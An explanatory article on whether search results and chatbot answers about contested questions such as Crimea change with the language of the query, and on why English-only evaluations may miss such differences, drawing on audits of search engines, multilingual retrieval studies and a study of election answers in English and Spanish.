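# Chatbot answers that change with the language of the question, and whether English-only evaluations miss them

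## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in many languages, including questions about wars, borders and governments. A language effect is the part of a difference between two answers that comes from the language of the question rather than from translation, wording or chance. It matters most on contested questions, where informed people or governments disagree about values, framing or facts. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, similarly describes political and religious subjects as ones on which reasonable people disagree and where what counts as appropriate may vary between regions and cultures.

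Russia and Ukraine both claim Crimea, a peninsula on the Black Sea. Most of its 2.4 million people are ethnic Russians who speak Russian, according to *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023), an early study that asked language models about territorial disputes in the claimants' own languages. The Soviet authorities transferred Crimea from the Russian republic to the Ukrainian one in 1954, and it stayed with Ukraine when the Soviet Union broke up. Russian forces took control in 2014, and Russia annexed the peninsula after a referendum held under occupation. The UN General Assembly declared the referendum invalid. Russia runs Crimea, but most governments still regard it as occupied Ukrainian territory. Talks in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 produced a prisoner exchange but no progress on territory, according to Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026).

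That question involves both fact and judgement. Russia governs the peninsula today, and the General Assembly's vote is on record, but whether historical ties can outweigh recognised borders is a matter of judgement. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), an audit of how models respond in different languages, presents the dispute as two statements, one basing Russia's claim on its historical ties to Crimea and the other basing Ukraine's claim on its internationally recognised borders. OpenAI (2025) separates fact from judgement in a similar way in its Model Spec, the rules it publishes for its models' behaviour. Under these rules, the model should favour the position with the strongest evidence on factual questions, but on moral questions it should generally give context, including different cultural perspectives, without taking a stance.

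The distinction changes what a language effect would mean. If a chatbot gives incompatible accounts of the UN vote in Russian and in Ukrainian, at least one of them is wrong. If it emphasizes history in Russian and borders in Ukrainian, no fact settles which answer is mistaken, but the chatbot is still applying two standards to one dispute. One side of a contested question may still have better evidence.

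Someone who types the Crimea question into a search engine in English, then in Russian, then in Ukrainian gets three lists of pages, which may contain different outlets in a different order. The pages also use different words for the same event. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million state media articles, includes Russian coverage in which Crimea "rejoined" Russia and Ukrainian coverage in which Russia "annexed" it. Each verb implies a judgement, which a reader who sees only that verb takes in along with the news. State media in both countries also publish in English, so the language of a page doesn't reliably show whose account it gives.

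Now suppose the same person puts the question to a chatbot three times. There is one answer per language instead of a list, and more things about it can vary:

- the pages it cites, if the chatbot searched the web;
- the facts it states, such as the 1954 transfer or the General Assembly vote;
- its stance, meaning the side it favours or how strongly it does so;
- the points it leaves out;
- whether it answers at all;
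- its tone, which might be flat and legal in one language and full of qualifications in another.

These can vary independently. Two answers might both favour Ukraine while only one mentions the referendum, and a study that recorded only the verdict would score them as identical. OpenAI's Model Spec treats several of these as ways of steering a user: concealing relevant facts, selective emphasis, omitting viewpoints and refusing to engage with a controversial topic.

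### Three claims that can come apart

Stated loosely, the worry is that search engines already show people different things in different languages, that chatbots must do the same, and that companies testing their chatbots in English will not notice. This bundles together three claims:

1. Search results on contested questions depend on the query language, the language in which someone types a search.
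2. Chatbot answers to contested questions depend on the prompt language, the language in which someone asks the chatbot.
3. English-only evaluations, whose prompts, answers and scoring rules are all in English, cannot detect that dependence.

Differences between languages in search results and in chatbot answers need separate evidence. Search results could vary a great deal by language while chatbots gave everyone the same account of Crimea. Even if every search engine returned the same pages, chatbot answers could vary because a chatbot also draws on its training.

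The claim that English-only evaluations miss these changes is partly true by definition, since a test in one language can't compare languages. The open question is how much a developer misses by running only that test. If answers barely change with language, the developer misses little. If they do change, the result depends on which languages the fault appears in. An English test might catch a model that favours one government in every language, but a model that favours that government only when asked in Russian could pass.

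### Why search results do not settle the matter for chatbots

A search engine ranks pages that other people wrote. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* describes a system that sorts through hundreds of billions of webpages and other content, using the words of the query, the relevance and usability of pages, the expertise of sources, and the searcher's location and settings. Ukrainian words match Ukrainian pages, so changing the language of a query should change the results. Google intends this, and Google (2023) gives the example of someone in France who searches in French, English or Arabic and expects results in the appropriate language. Whether the pages also differ in viewpoint is a separate question.

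A chatbot writes new text, and what it writes depends first on how its developer trained it. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of a passage. The training program compares the prediction with the actual text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make later predictions better. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text teaches the model grammar, many facts, and the habits of phrasing that went with them. The text covers many languages, some in far greater quantity than others, but the model does not store what it learns from each language separately. Something it learned from English pages may or may not appear in a Russian answer.

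Post-training is later training that shapes how the model answers, refuses and speaks. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or reward some of its responses over others. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude on written character traits, some of which concern even-handedness. It gives its constitution final authority, so any other training should be consistent with it. Under the constitution, Claude should give balanced information on political questions and, where possible, use neutral terms rather than politically loaded ones. A model that met this standard equally well in every language would choose its verb for the events of 2014 by the same rule in Russian as in Ukrainian, but training is not guaranteed to carry over that evenly.

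The constitution also makes replying in the user's language a default. Changing the prompt language therefore usually changes both the language the model reads and the language it writes, and either could affect the answer.

Many chatbots can also search the web. The system sends out a query, fetches some pages and adds their text to the user's question. The model then writes an answer from those pages and what it learned in training. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) uses Crimea as a case to compare the answers that models write from training alone with those they write after retrieving documents. Some of those documents may be in a different language from the question, and researchers call finding them cross-lingual retrieval.

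Today's search rankings can therefore directly affect a chatbot's answer only when the chatbot searches the web. Even then, it might turn a Russian question into an English query, or read pages in several languages and weigh them in ways the rankings would not predict. Post-training might also make the three answers on Crimea more alike, even if the search results differed. If the search results were identical in all three languages, pretraining or uneven post-training could still have made the answers differ. Finding out whether chatbot answers depend on language requires collecting answers in each language and comparing them.

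A language effect would also be harder for users to spot in a chatbot than in a search engine. Search results name several outlets for the user to choose from, while a chatbot gives a single account. The user would have to ask again in another language to learn that a different account was available.

### Language, interface and location

A Ukrainian living in Warsaw might type a search in Ukrainian on a phone whose menus are in Polish. Her query language is Ukrainian, her interface language is Polish and her location is Poland. Google lists these on a help page as separate factors in choosing the language of results, along with the preferences that a browser or device passes on, and calls the language of the query "especially important". Location helps when a word is spelled the same in several languages, as "taxi" is.

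Programmers can set some of these factors one at a time. Google's *Method*, a reference page for its custom search service, lists separate settings for these. One sets the interface language, another gives the user's country and boosts pages from there, and a third restricts results to documents in a chosen language. The query goes in a separate field. Ordinary users have less control. Google uses the area they search from, their language and their type of device even when they have turned off personalised recommendations.

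Studies often change several of these together, which makes it hard to attribute their results to language. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), an audit of search results on the Israel-Palestine conflict, ran automated browsers from different locations and, in a second phase, also set each browser to the main language of its location. Two browsers in different countries then differed in both location and language, so either could explain a difference in their results. *SWARM* (2026), a study of Russian propaganda in search results, avoids this problem. Its scripts issued every query from all six of its regions, which included Nevada, Mumbai and Warsaw, so a researcher can compare languages within one location.

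Prompt language refers only to the language of the question. Chatbot studies can confuse its effect with the effects of other settings. A tester in Kyiv who uses a Ukrainian interface and asks in Ukrainian differs from a tester in New York who does everything in English in location, interface language and prompt language. If the chatbot searches the web, location may affect which pages it finds. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of prompt language have to keep the other settings fixed.

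### Evaluation suites and graders

Developers learn how their chatbots behave largely through evaluations. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation as a test that gives an AI system an input and applies grading logic to the output. An evaluation suite is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring method, which a developer can rerun on each new model to see what has changed. A suite on territorial disputes might ask about Crimea, Taiwan and Kashmir, each in several wordings, and score every answer for accuracy and balance.

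A program can score an arithmetic answer by comparing it with the right number, but it cannot score three paragraphs on Crimea that way, and human readers are slow and expensive. Developers therefore often use an LLM grader, a language model that scores another model's answers, usually by following written instructions. Anthropic's guide says these graders capture nuance and handle free-form text, but that they can score inconsistently and developers need to calibrate them against human graders. In a multilingual suite, the grader must also apply the same standard to Ukrainian and English answers, and developers cannot assume that it does.

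A suite can start in English and expand later, as OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) did with its prompts on US politics and culture. Because a model's answers vary between runs in any language, comparisons across languages need a same-language baseline, which is how much the answers differ when someone repeats a question in the same language. A gap between the Russian and Ukrainian answers on Crimea can count as a language effect only to the extent that it exceeds that baseline.

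## How the language of a query changes search results

Most of what outsiders know about how search engines work internally concerns Google. The company publishes help pages for searchers and site owners, and the US government's antitrust case against it made more details public. Pandu Nayak, a Google engineer, testified at the trial in 2023, and a trade-press article, *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak*, quotes him at length. The US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) is a court exhibit with notes from a later call with him.

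### From a query to a ranked page

Before anyone searches, Google downloads pages and builds an index from them. The index records each page's language and the country its content is local to, according to Google's guide to how search works. Google identifies the language from the visible text and ignores the language label in the page's code, according to its *Managing multi-regional and multilingual sites*. The program that downloads pages usually works from the United States and doesn't request a particular language, so if a site changes its language to suit each visitor, Google may download only one version.

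Google's index is like the one at the back of a book. For every word, it lists the pages that contain it. When someone types "Crimea referendum", Google takes the list for each word and keeps the pages that are on both. Nayak described this as the core of retrieval. In 2020 the index held perhaps 400 billion documents, and this step cuts them to tens of thousands.

The language of a query narrows the pool of candidate pages before most of the ranking. Crimea is Крым in Russian and Крим in Ukrainian. The spellings differ by only one letter, but each has its own list of pages, and few pages are on both. Google has documented these lists. It is a fairly safe inference that they act as a language filter, but Google's account gives no figures for how many candidates in each language get through.

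Some search results are in a different language from the query. A name such as Hamas is spelled the same in English and Portuguese, so a query in one language can match pages in the other. Google also looks for synonyms and related terms, and its RankEmbed system represents queries and pages as points in a mathematical space, with similar meanings close together. Such a system could in principle match a Ukrainian query with an English page that shares none of its words. Google says it shows pages in other languages when they are helpful, especially if there isn't enough information in the language of the search.

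Google also has to infer which language the searcher wants to read, and it normally goes by the language of the query. According to Google's search tips, someone whose settings are in English but who searches in Chinese may find that the most relevant results are in Chinese. Interface language, browser preferences and location can also make results in a particular language more likely without excluding others. Searchers who want to exclude other languages have to apply a filter themselves. Google lists these factors but doesn't say how much weight each one has.

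Google then scores its tens of thousands of candidate pages on perhaps a hundred signals and passes the top several hundred to machine-learning systems. Some of the signals come from links. A page ranks higher if prominent sites link to it, and the words of the link also count. A search for "the google blog" brings up the company's blog, The Keyword, because other sites use those words when they link to it. People mostly link to pages their readers can understand, so a Ukrainian page probably gets its links, and the words in them, from other Ukrainian pages, though Google doesn't say this in its own account.

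Past clicks are another signal. A system called Navboost counts how often people who typed a given query clicked on a given page over the previous 13 months. Google splits the counts by location and device type. The court documents do not list language as a separate split, but each language should still build up its own click history, because the counts belong to particular queries and a Russian query is a different string of letters from a Ukrainian one. This is also an inference, and Nayak cautioned that Navboost is one signal among many and can't help pages that nobody has clicked on yet.

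Google says it does not design its relevance signals to analyse a page's viewpoint or political leaning, but results can still differ in viewpoint between languages. If most Russian-language pages about Crimea in 2014 use the word "rejoined", and people searching in Russian click on them, a system that counts words, links and clicks will rank those pages highly even without a rule about Crimea.

In 2018, Google's Danny Sullivan wrote that location and language explain far more of the difference between two people's search results than personalisation does, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2018). He mentioned location and language together, so auditors outside Google have to separate their effects by changing one setting at a time and comparing the results.

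### Measuring the overlap between two lists

Two identical searches can return different results. Google says time may be one of the biggest reasons, since new pages appear within minutes and changes to its ranking system reach some data centres before others. Audits that compare search results across languages therefore also need to compare repeated searches in the same language.

The simplest measure is the Jaccard index, which Magno, Araújo and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes in Search Engine Results*, used to compare image searches. It divides the number of items that two lists share by the number of different items in the two lists together:

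J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

An index of 0 means the lists have nothing in common, and 1 means they contain the same items. Suppose a search about Crimea in Russian and one in Ukrainian each return ten pages, and two pages are on both lists. Together the lists contain 10 + 10 − 2 = 18 different pages, so the index is 2/18, or 0.11. Suppose someone then repeats the Russian search an hour later and gets eight of the same pages and two new ones. The two Russian lists contain 12 different pages, so the index is 8/12, or 0.67.

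Changing the language lowered the overlap from the baseline of 0.67 to 0.11. The overlap index is the number of shared pages divided by the number of distinct pages across both lists, so two lists of ten that share five pages score 5/15, or 0.33, rather than 0.5.

The Jaccard index ignores the order of results, although people pay most attention to the top of the page. *Digital Gatekeeping* therefore uses rank-biased overlap, which compares the first result on each list, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. In that study, each comparison counts 70% as much as the one before. Two lists of ten that share only two pages have a Jaccard index of 0.11 wherever those pages appear. Their rank-biased overlap is about 0.73 if the shared pages are first and second on both lists, but below 0.01 if they are ninth and tenth on both.

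Web audits usually apply these measures to page addresses. The Russian and Ukrainian editions of one article have different addresses, so they count as two pages even if their content is the same. Low overlap shows that people are reading different pages, but the information in those pages may or may not differ.

Magno and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing pictures, which need no translation. They searched for "woman", "beautiful woman" and "ugly woman" in the official languages of 42 countries on Google and 22 on Bing, and reduced each image to a digital fingerprint so that copies on different sites would count as one. Countries had many images in common if they shared a language and almost none otherwise. The researchers attribute this to the engines indexing an image by the words around it on the page. When they limited each search to sites from the country itself, even countries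 with the same language had almost no images in common. Mexico and Spain had been getting similar pictures because their results came from the same set of Spanish-language sites.

That study is ten years old and isn't about wars or governments. But the search results stayed similar when the country changed and the language stayed the same, so the country alone can't explain the differences between languages.

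### Twelve languages from one location

Luo, Puett and Smith (2023), in *A "Perspectival" Mirror of the Elephant*, did the reverse, keeping the location set to the United States and changing the language of the search. Between March 2022 and February 2023 they searched in 12 Asian and European languages for Buddhism and related terms, and for subjects such as liberalism, Marxism, colonisation and Iran. They collected the titles of Google's top 50 results, translated them into English by machine and corrected the translations by hand. They then scored each pair of languages on how much their titles used the same distinctive words.

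No two languages gave closely similar results for Buddhism, although the European languages formed a loose cluster at a score of about 0.6. The researchers warn against taking the scores literally. The English results included meditation centres and educational sites, while several Chinese results were government pages, some of them about how monasteries should operate. The Vietnamese results featured large Buddhist organisations and their ceremonies.

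In two of the examples, results differed between languages for different reasons. In Vietnamese, eight of the ten first-page results for karma in Buddhism explained how to get rid of bad karma. English pages with similar advice exist, but Google placed them around 150th, so the difference came from ranking. For the Dalai Lama, the Nobel Prize website's biography was in the top five in English, French and German. It was missing in Chinese because the site has no Chinese version, so ranking Chinese pages differently would not have added it. A large share of the Chinese results came from sites that the Chinese government regulates, but the results still varied. Some condemned the Dalai Lama over self-immolations in Tibet, and others described his insistence on peace.

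The top English results on liberalism contained very little criticism and didn't mention neoliberalism, a word that critics of free-market policy often use. French, German, Italian and Spanish results each included a few articles on liberalism's limits or failures, and nearly every Asian language had at least one page about neoliberalism. Luo put the contrast more strongly in an interview for The Harvard Gazette's *The answer to your search may depend on where you live*, saying that the top Chinese results tended to be negative. She also said that English searches about good economic policy led to free markets and limited government, while French and Italian ones led to more protective policies. The paper's examples are too few to show an outright reversal and better fit a difference in emphasis.

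YouTube's top 35 video titles on Buddhism had less in common across languages than Google's results did, and the European languages no longer formed a cluster. Wikipedia's language editions share a neutrality rule, and their articles differed little in tone or viewpoint, but they covered different material. For instance, the French article on Buddhist meditation had a section on neuroscience, while the Chinese one covered only Chinese Buddhism. Contributors rarely cited sources in another language.

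The study has several weaknesses. Its method includes no repeat searches in the same language, so there is no measure of how much results vary by chance. Machine translation may make some languages look further apart than they are. Some terms also change meaning in translation: a Vietnamese search for "solar system" returned pages about solar panels and solar water heaters, which do not reflect a Vietnamese perspective on astronomy. The researchers relied on their own reading of selected pages to describe viewpoints. Still, chance is unlikely to explain why a search returned government pages on monasteries in one language and meditation centres in another.

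Luo and colleagues also asked ChatGPT who Amitabha Buddha is, using the version OpenAI was running on 13 February 2023. They repeated the question several times in several languages. The answers were nearly identical and resembled the English search results, with none of the chanting instructions that were prominent in the Chinese ones. The researchers attributed this to training data that was mostly English. The finding comes from a handful of questions to a model that OpenAI replaced long ago, so it doesn't apply to current chatbots, but it does show that in early 2023 search results could vary by language while a chatbot's answers stayed the same. By contrast, the ChatGPT version built into Bing, which searched the web in the language of the question, called Buddhism "a religion and philosophy" in English and "an atheist religion" in Thai.

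### When language and country change together

Other audits imitate real users more closely, and so pair each language with a location. *Digital Gatekeeping* tested 54 queries on Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo in the spring of 2024. Half concerned the Israel-Palestine conflict, such as a query about Al-Shifa hospital, and half were everyday searches, such as how to tie a tie. Automated browsers connected through Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York. The first phase varied only location, and the second also set the browsers to the local language (Hebrew, Arabic, Portuguese or English). The third used ten of the conflict queries and gave the browsers a history of visits to local news pages.

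The researchers compared browsers with different settings and, as a baseline, browsers with identical settings. Results generally differed more between locations than within them, and the differences were larger for queries about the conflict. Adding the browser language widened the gap between locations, most clearly on Google.

That is some evidence that browser language adds to the effect of location, but the study cannot separate the two, and its phases took place at different times while the news was changing. Every browser used the same queries, mostly in English. The audit therefore varied the browser language, which Google says may help it choose a language, but not the language of the query, which Google calls especially important. It did not test whether the same questions typed in Hebrew and Arabic would have produced larger differences.

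The team also tried to measure viewpoint by having paid raters and the model GPT-4o place news articles on a scale from pro-Israel to pro-Palestine. The mix of articles differed by location. But GPT-4o rated many more as neutral than the human raters did, so the measured size of any slant depends partly on the rater.

Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression*, found that language and location made little difference. They collected more than 1.5 million results on LGBTIQ+ subjects from eight European countries between April and June 2024, using Google, Bing, Yandex and Mojeek, a small British search engine. Their analysis covers the 561,317 results from the UK, Germany and France, because NewsGuard, the company whose ratings they used, rates websites only in English, German and French. NewsGuard gives each site a credibility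 score from 0 to 100 and labels its political orientation.

The choice of search engine mattered most. Of the ten results on a first page, an average of 0.1 on Bing, 0.3 on Google, 1.9 on Yandex and 2.9 on Mojeek came from sites below NewsGuard's threshold of 60. The next largest effect came from whether the query was worded neutrally, such as "gay rights", or negatively, such as "gay agenda". For queries about topics, negative wording raised the share of results from sites with a record of disinformation from 2% to 14% on Yandex, from 3% to 9% on Mojeek and from 0.1% to 1.4% on Google. Differences between the three countries were minor, and some had no clear pattern.

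Here too, language and country changed together, since the researchers always used the local language. This matters less when changing both makes little difference, because neither is then likely to make much difference by itself, unless their effects cancel out. A bigger complication is that local specialists compiled the queries separately for each language instead of translating them, and often chose people known only in their own country.

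The choice of measure matters even more. Rönnback and colleagues scored the credibility and slant of sources, not how many pages the results shared. Searchers in London and Paris could see no pages in common (a Jaccard index of 0) and still get equally credible sources. So the finding by Rönnback and colleagues is compatible with that of Luo and colleagues, who looked at what the pages were about. Rönnback and colleagues also studied three Western European countries where no government controls much of the press.

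### Russian, Ukrainian and English queries

The Russian state runs or funds many of the outlets that publish in Russian. *Algorithmically Curated Lies* (2024) classified the sources that Google, Bing and Yandex returned for queries about the false story of US biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. On Google, Kremlin-sponsored sources made up 42.9% of the results for the Russian query and 1.5% for the Ukrainian query. On Bing, they made up 55.4% for Russian, 16.9% for German, 15.4% for English and 0.8% for Ukrainian. On Yandex, their share ranged from 19.8% to 89.5% across languages and was 38.4% for Ukrainian.

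Language and search engine mattered roughly equally on this story. On Google, switching from Ukrainian to Russian raised the state-sponsored share by about 41 percentage points. Keeping the query in Ukrainian and switching from Google to Yandex raised it by about 37 points. In the LGBTIQ+ audit, by contrast, language played a minor role.

Russian state media publish far more in Russian than in Ukrainian, which probably explains much of the gap on Google and Bing. It can't explain all of it, because Yandex found enough such sources to fill more than a third of its Ukrainian results. The percentages are also based on who published a page, not what it says, and a Western newspaper might repeat the story in order to debunk it. The Russian government itself promoted this story, so the gap is likely to be wider than on an average political question.

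*Who Provides the Largest Megaphone?* (2023) compares Google and Yandex within Russia and finds that both frequently returned state-controlled outlets. Google did so at the higher absolute rate, but Yandex ranked those outlets higher relative to how often it returned news at all. The study used different tools to collect results from each engine and did not compare query languages. Its finding is consistent with the large state-sponsored share in Google's Russian results about the laboratories.

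A cleaner test would ask the same questions in several languages from the same places. *Auditing Source Diversity Bias in Video Search Results Using Virtual Agents* (2021) partly follows this design. It runs 31 English queries, on subjects including US elections and the Holocaust, and their Russian translations on five search engines to see whether a few websites dominate video results.

The scripts in *SWARM* sent queries in nine languages to Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo on 29 and 30 January 2024, using both a neutral and a propaganda-style wording for each story. The data could therefore separate the effect of language from those of location, engine and wording. The searches returned 1.3 million listings but only 30,265 different pages. However, the researchers wanted to build a collection for detecting propaganda, so they drew 300 documents per language, and that sample doesn't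 by itself measure how much the rankings changed with language.

### When query language matters much or little

How much search results vary by language depends heavily on the subject. Luo and colleagues found little variation for "Jacobian matrix", "automatic differentiation" and "hidden Markov chain", which have fixed definitions and short histories and are written about mostly by specialists. Older scientific subjects varied more because pages about them also discuss history and culture. Narrower religious topics varied even more, perhaps because there are fewer pages to choose from and a few publishers can take up most of the top results. Luo said that filtering by language can be neutral or even useful for a practical question such as visa requirements.

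Search results also depend on who publishes in the query's language and how many countries share it. People in Spanish-speaking countries can use one another's sites, so a search in Mexico can return pages from Spain. A shared language can also bring up pages from publishers who have little in common with the searcher. Many Ukrainians speak Russian, for example, and those who search in it may get results that include Russian state media, whatever they think of the Russian government.

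Search results in a small language can either differ from English results or overlap with them. Luo and colleagues found that Google ranked Facebook posts highly where a language had few trustworthy websites, and that Nepali searches returned many PDF files instead of ordinary pages. But Google also adds results in other languages when it finds too little in the language of the search, so someone searching in a small language could read some of the same pages as an English speaker. This would not happen to someone searching in Russian or Chinese, because Google has millions of pages to choose from in those languages.

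## How the language of a prompt changes the sources a chatbot retrieves

When a chatbot answers from web pages (retrieval-augmented generation), the language of the prompt can affect whether it searches, which queries it writes, which passages it selects and how it uses them. One step can undo the effect of another. For example, a chatbot that writes an English query for a Ukrainian question may find the same pages as it would for the same question in English.

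### Whether the chatbot searches, and in which language

Some chatbots cite fewer sources, or none, when the question isn't in English. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of AI answers about mental health, put the same three questions to several products in seven languages. ChatGPT cited an average of 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana. It cited nothing in 33% of its Twi answers and 23% of its Japanese ones. Perplexity, an AI search engine, averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in every language, so the drop isn't inevitable. On a Chinese service, English questions can be the ones that get less. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) submitted 500 English queries to Baidu, and only 20 produced an AI-written overview.

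When ChatGPT does search, it often uses English even if the user wrote in another language. Rudzki's *ChatGPT searches in English, even when you don't* analysed more than 10 million prompts and the 20 million background queries that ChatGPT wrote for them. It included only prompts whose language matched the user's location, such as Polish prompts from Poland. For non-English prompts, 43% of the background queries were in English. About 78% of these prompts led to at least one English query, ranging from 66% for Spanish to 94% for Turkish. ChatGPT typically started in the user's language and then switched to English, so a user in Germany got a mixture of German and English results, while a user in Britain got only English ones.

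ChatGPT can also change a question's meaning when it rewrites it as search queries. For a Spanish question about the best cosmetics brands, one of its queries added the word "global", which puts Spanish brands at a disadvantage. When Rudzki asked in Polish which political parties are best, ChatGPT often cited English pages from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

The figures come from Peec AI, which sells businesses advice on appearing in AI answers, and the political examples come from a handful of informal tests. Still, the basic pattern is hard to dismiss given the scale of the data. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, also reports that ChatGPT strongly favours English pages, but Google's AI search and Microsoft's Copilot do not.

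Citations alone can't show what causes such a preference. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that chatbots cited English sources even for questions about regions where people speak other languages. It lists four possible reasons: more English coverage of the events, mostly English training data, a search engine that ranks English pages higher, and models that phrase their queries in ways that favour English. Rudzki's data support the last explanation for ChatGPT but don't rule out the others.

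### How a query in one language finds a page in another

Cross-lingual retrieval often relies on the approach behind Google's RankEmbed, which matches texts by meaning instead of by shared words. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The system then compares the query vector q with each passage vector d by the cosine of the angle between them:

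cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths, and dividing by it keeps length from affecting the result. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Embedding models capture some trace of a text's language along with its meaning, so a sentence and its translation get different vectors. In the made-up example below, each vector has three numbers. The first measures how much the text concerns the UN vote on Crimea, and the second measures how much it concerns Crimea's history in general. The third is 1 for Ukrainian and −1 for English.

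| Text | Vector | Cosine with the query | Cosine if the third number is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query in Ukrainian about the UN vote | (2, 0, 1) | | |
| English passage entirely about the vote | (2, 0, −1) | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Ukrainian passage on Crimea's history that mentions the vote | (1, 1, 1) | 3/√15 = 0.77 | 0.71 |

The Ukrainian passage ranks first, although the English one answers the question better. Halving the third number in all three vectors changes the scores to 0.88 for the English passage and 0.73 for the Ukrainian one, which puts the English passage first. The ranking therefore depends on how strong the trace of language is compared with the difference in relevance. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single one of them holds the language, but the same ranking error can happen. Since the system passes only the top few passages to the model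 that writes the answer, that model might never receive the English one.

### Language preference in the retriever

The retriever is the part of the system that finds and ranks passages. In *Faux Polyglot*, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024) tested retrieval with 170 documents they created about an invented festival and an invented war, so that facts from the models' training data would not interfere. The documents were in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi, and the researchers ran queries in each language through eight embedding models. On average, 68% of the top ten documents were in the language of the query, compared with 20% for an even spread over the five languages. The preference was about as strong for factual questions about the festival as for questions of opinion about the war.

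Because the researchers had translated the documents into all the languages, a retriever that picked the copy in the question's language often missed no information. Russian and Ukrainian pages about Crimea are not translations of each other, so the same preference would change the information the chatbot receives.

The preference for passages in the query language was weaker with real documents. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* introduced BordIRlines, a dataset that pairs 720 questions about 251 disputed territories with Wikipedia passages in 49 languages. When the researchers searched several language editions together, OpenAI's embedding model was 1.29 times as likely to retrieve a passage in the query language as one in another language, and M3, an open model, was 1.64 times as likely. OpenAI's model also returned about 1.7 times as many English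 passages as M3 did, so a developer's choice of embedding model affects which languages a chatbot's sources are in.

Researchers disagree about how much retrievers favour English itself. In *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, Park and Lee (2025) translated retrieved passages into different languages and measured how far each translation raised them in the ranking. On their scale, 100 means every translated passage rose to first place. For French questions, English translations scored about 47 and French translations about 43.

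A follow-up by Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, traced much of this to the test questions. English Wikipedia accounted for 73% of the available answer passages, and none of the six other editions listed accounted for more than 1.4%. A retriever looking for answers would therefore return English pages even if it had no preference for English. After the researchers adjusted for this statistically, most of the English preference disappeared and a preference for the query's own language stood out. They overstate the change somewhat, since French, Italian and Spanish queries still scored slightly higher with English passages than with passages in their own language.

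For contested questions, the adjusted result is probably the better guide. The answer to a trivia question is often available only in English, but Crimea has extensive coverage in Russian, Ukrainian and English, so a retriever that ranks documents in the query language slightly higher can return only documents in that language.

### Language preference in the model that writes the answer

Even if every user's chatbot received the same passages, its answers could still vary with the language of the question, because the model might use the passages differently. Sharma and colleagues tested this by skipping retrieval and giving models two sets of documents, usually in different languages and with partly conflicting content. The answers followed the document in the question's language 42% of the time and the one in the other language 30%. Another 9% drew on both, and 20% matched neither.

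The kind of question mattered here, though it had not for the retriever. Answers to broad requests for a summary drew on the same-language document 57% of the time and the foreign-language one 25% of the time. When the question asked for a fact that only one of the documents contained, the rates were almost equal, at 41% and 40%. Neutral questions about the war fell in between, at 45% and 34%. Someone who already knows what the other side says can ask for it, but a general question tends to return the account in the user's own language. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which are several generations old.

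In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) changed a document's language while keeping its content the same. They took sentences with a known correct citation, gave a model all the source documents in English, and then replaced the correct document with a machine translation. If the model now cited the wrong document, the language was the likely cause. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, cited the correct document 86% of the time when it was in English, 75% when it was in Russian and 67% when it was in Arabic. All six models tested did worse with every other language than with English. Poor translation could explain some of the drop, although the researchers found no meaningful link between translation quality and the size of the preference for English.

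Those questions were in English. Ki and colleagues also translated the questions and compared four arrangements of document languages across 48 combinations of model and language. In 28 of the 48, compared with about 12 expected by chance, the model cited most accurately when the correct document was in the question's language and the rest were in English. The arrangement affected larger models less. In a further test with one relevant and one irrelevant document, models sometimes cited the irrelevant document when it was in English and the relevant one was not.

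The same document can support opposite conclusions. For the Spratly Islands, which China, Vietnam and several other governments claim, BordIRlines restricted the search to English Wikipedia, and the search returned one neutral passage for questions in every language. GPT-4o used the documents to describe Vietnam's claims as well established when asked in Vietnamese, but when asked in Chinese, it wrote that China claims a significant portion of the islands, and it chose China. The retriever can't have caused that difference. More likely, the model's training or the wording of the question affected how GPT-4o read the passage.

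*MLAIRE* (2026), a method for evaluating multilingual retrieval, treats a preference for sources in the user's language as partly reflecting what users legitimately want, since people can check a source only if they can read it. In its tests, models also answered more accurately from a passage in the query language than from an English passage with the same meaning. The preference does harm when passages in different languages differ in content.

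### Live assistants on US elections

Tests of individual components don't show how much of this effect remains in a finished product. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, uses 2,400 answers collected from six chatbots in June 2026. The researchers left web search on, unlike OpenAI in its evaluation of political bias. They asked each chatbot 20 questions about each of ten US states, in both English and Spanish. Fifteen were ordinary voter questions, such as whether a person can vote by mail, and five were leading questions about false or disputed claims, such as whether an FBI investigation confirmed fraud. The researchers set the location to the relevant state for both languages, so location can't explain differences between the English and Spanish answers.

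| Result across all six chatbots | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Voter questions: accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Voter questions: outdated or wrong | 12% | 18% |
| Leading questions: answer refuted the claim | 91% | 89% |
| Leading questions: answer directed the user to official sources | 81% | 69% |
| Leading questions: answer cited no sources | about 3% | about 17% |

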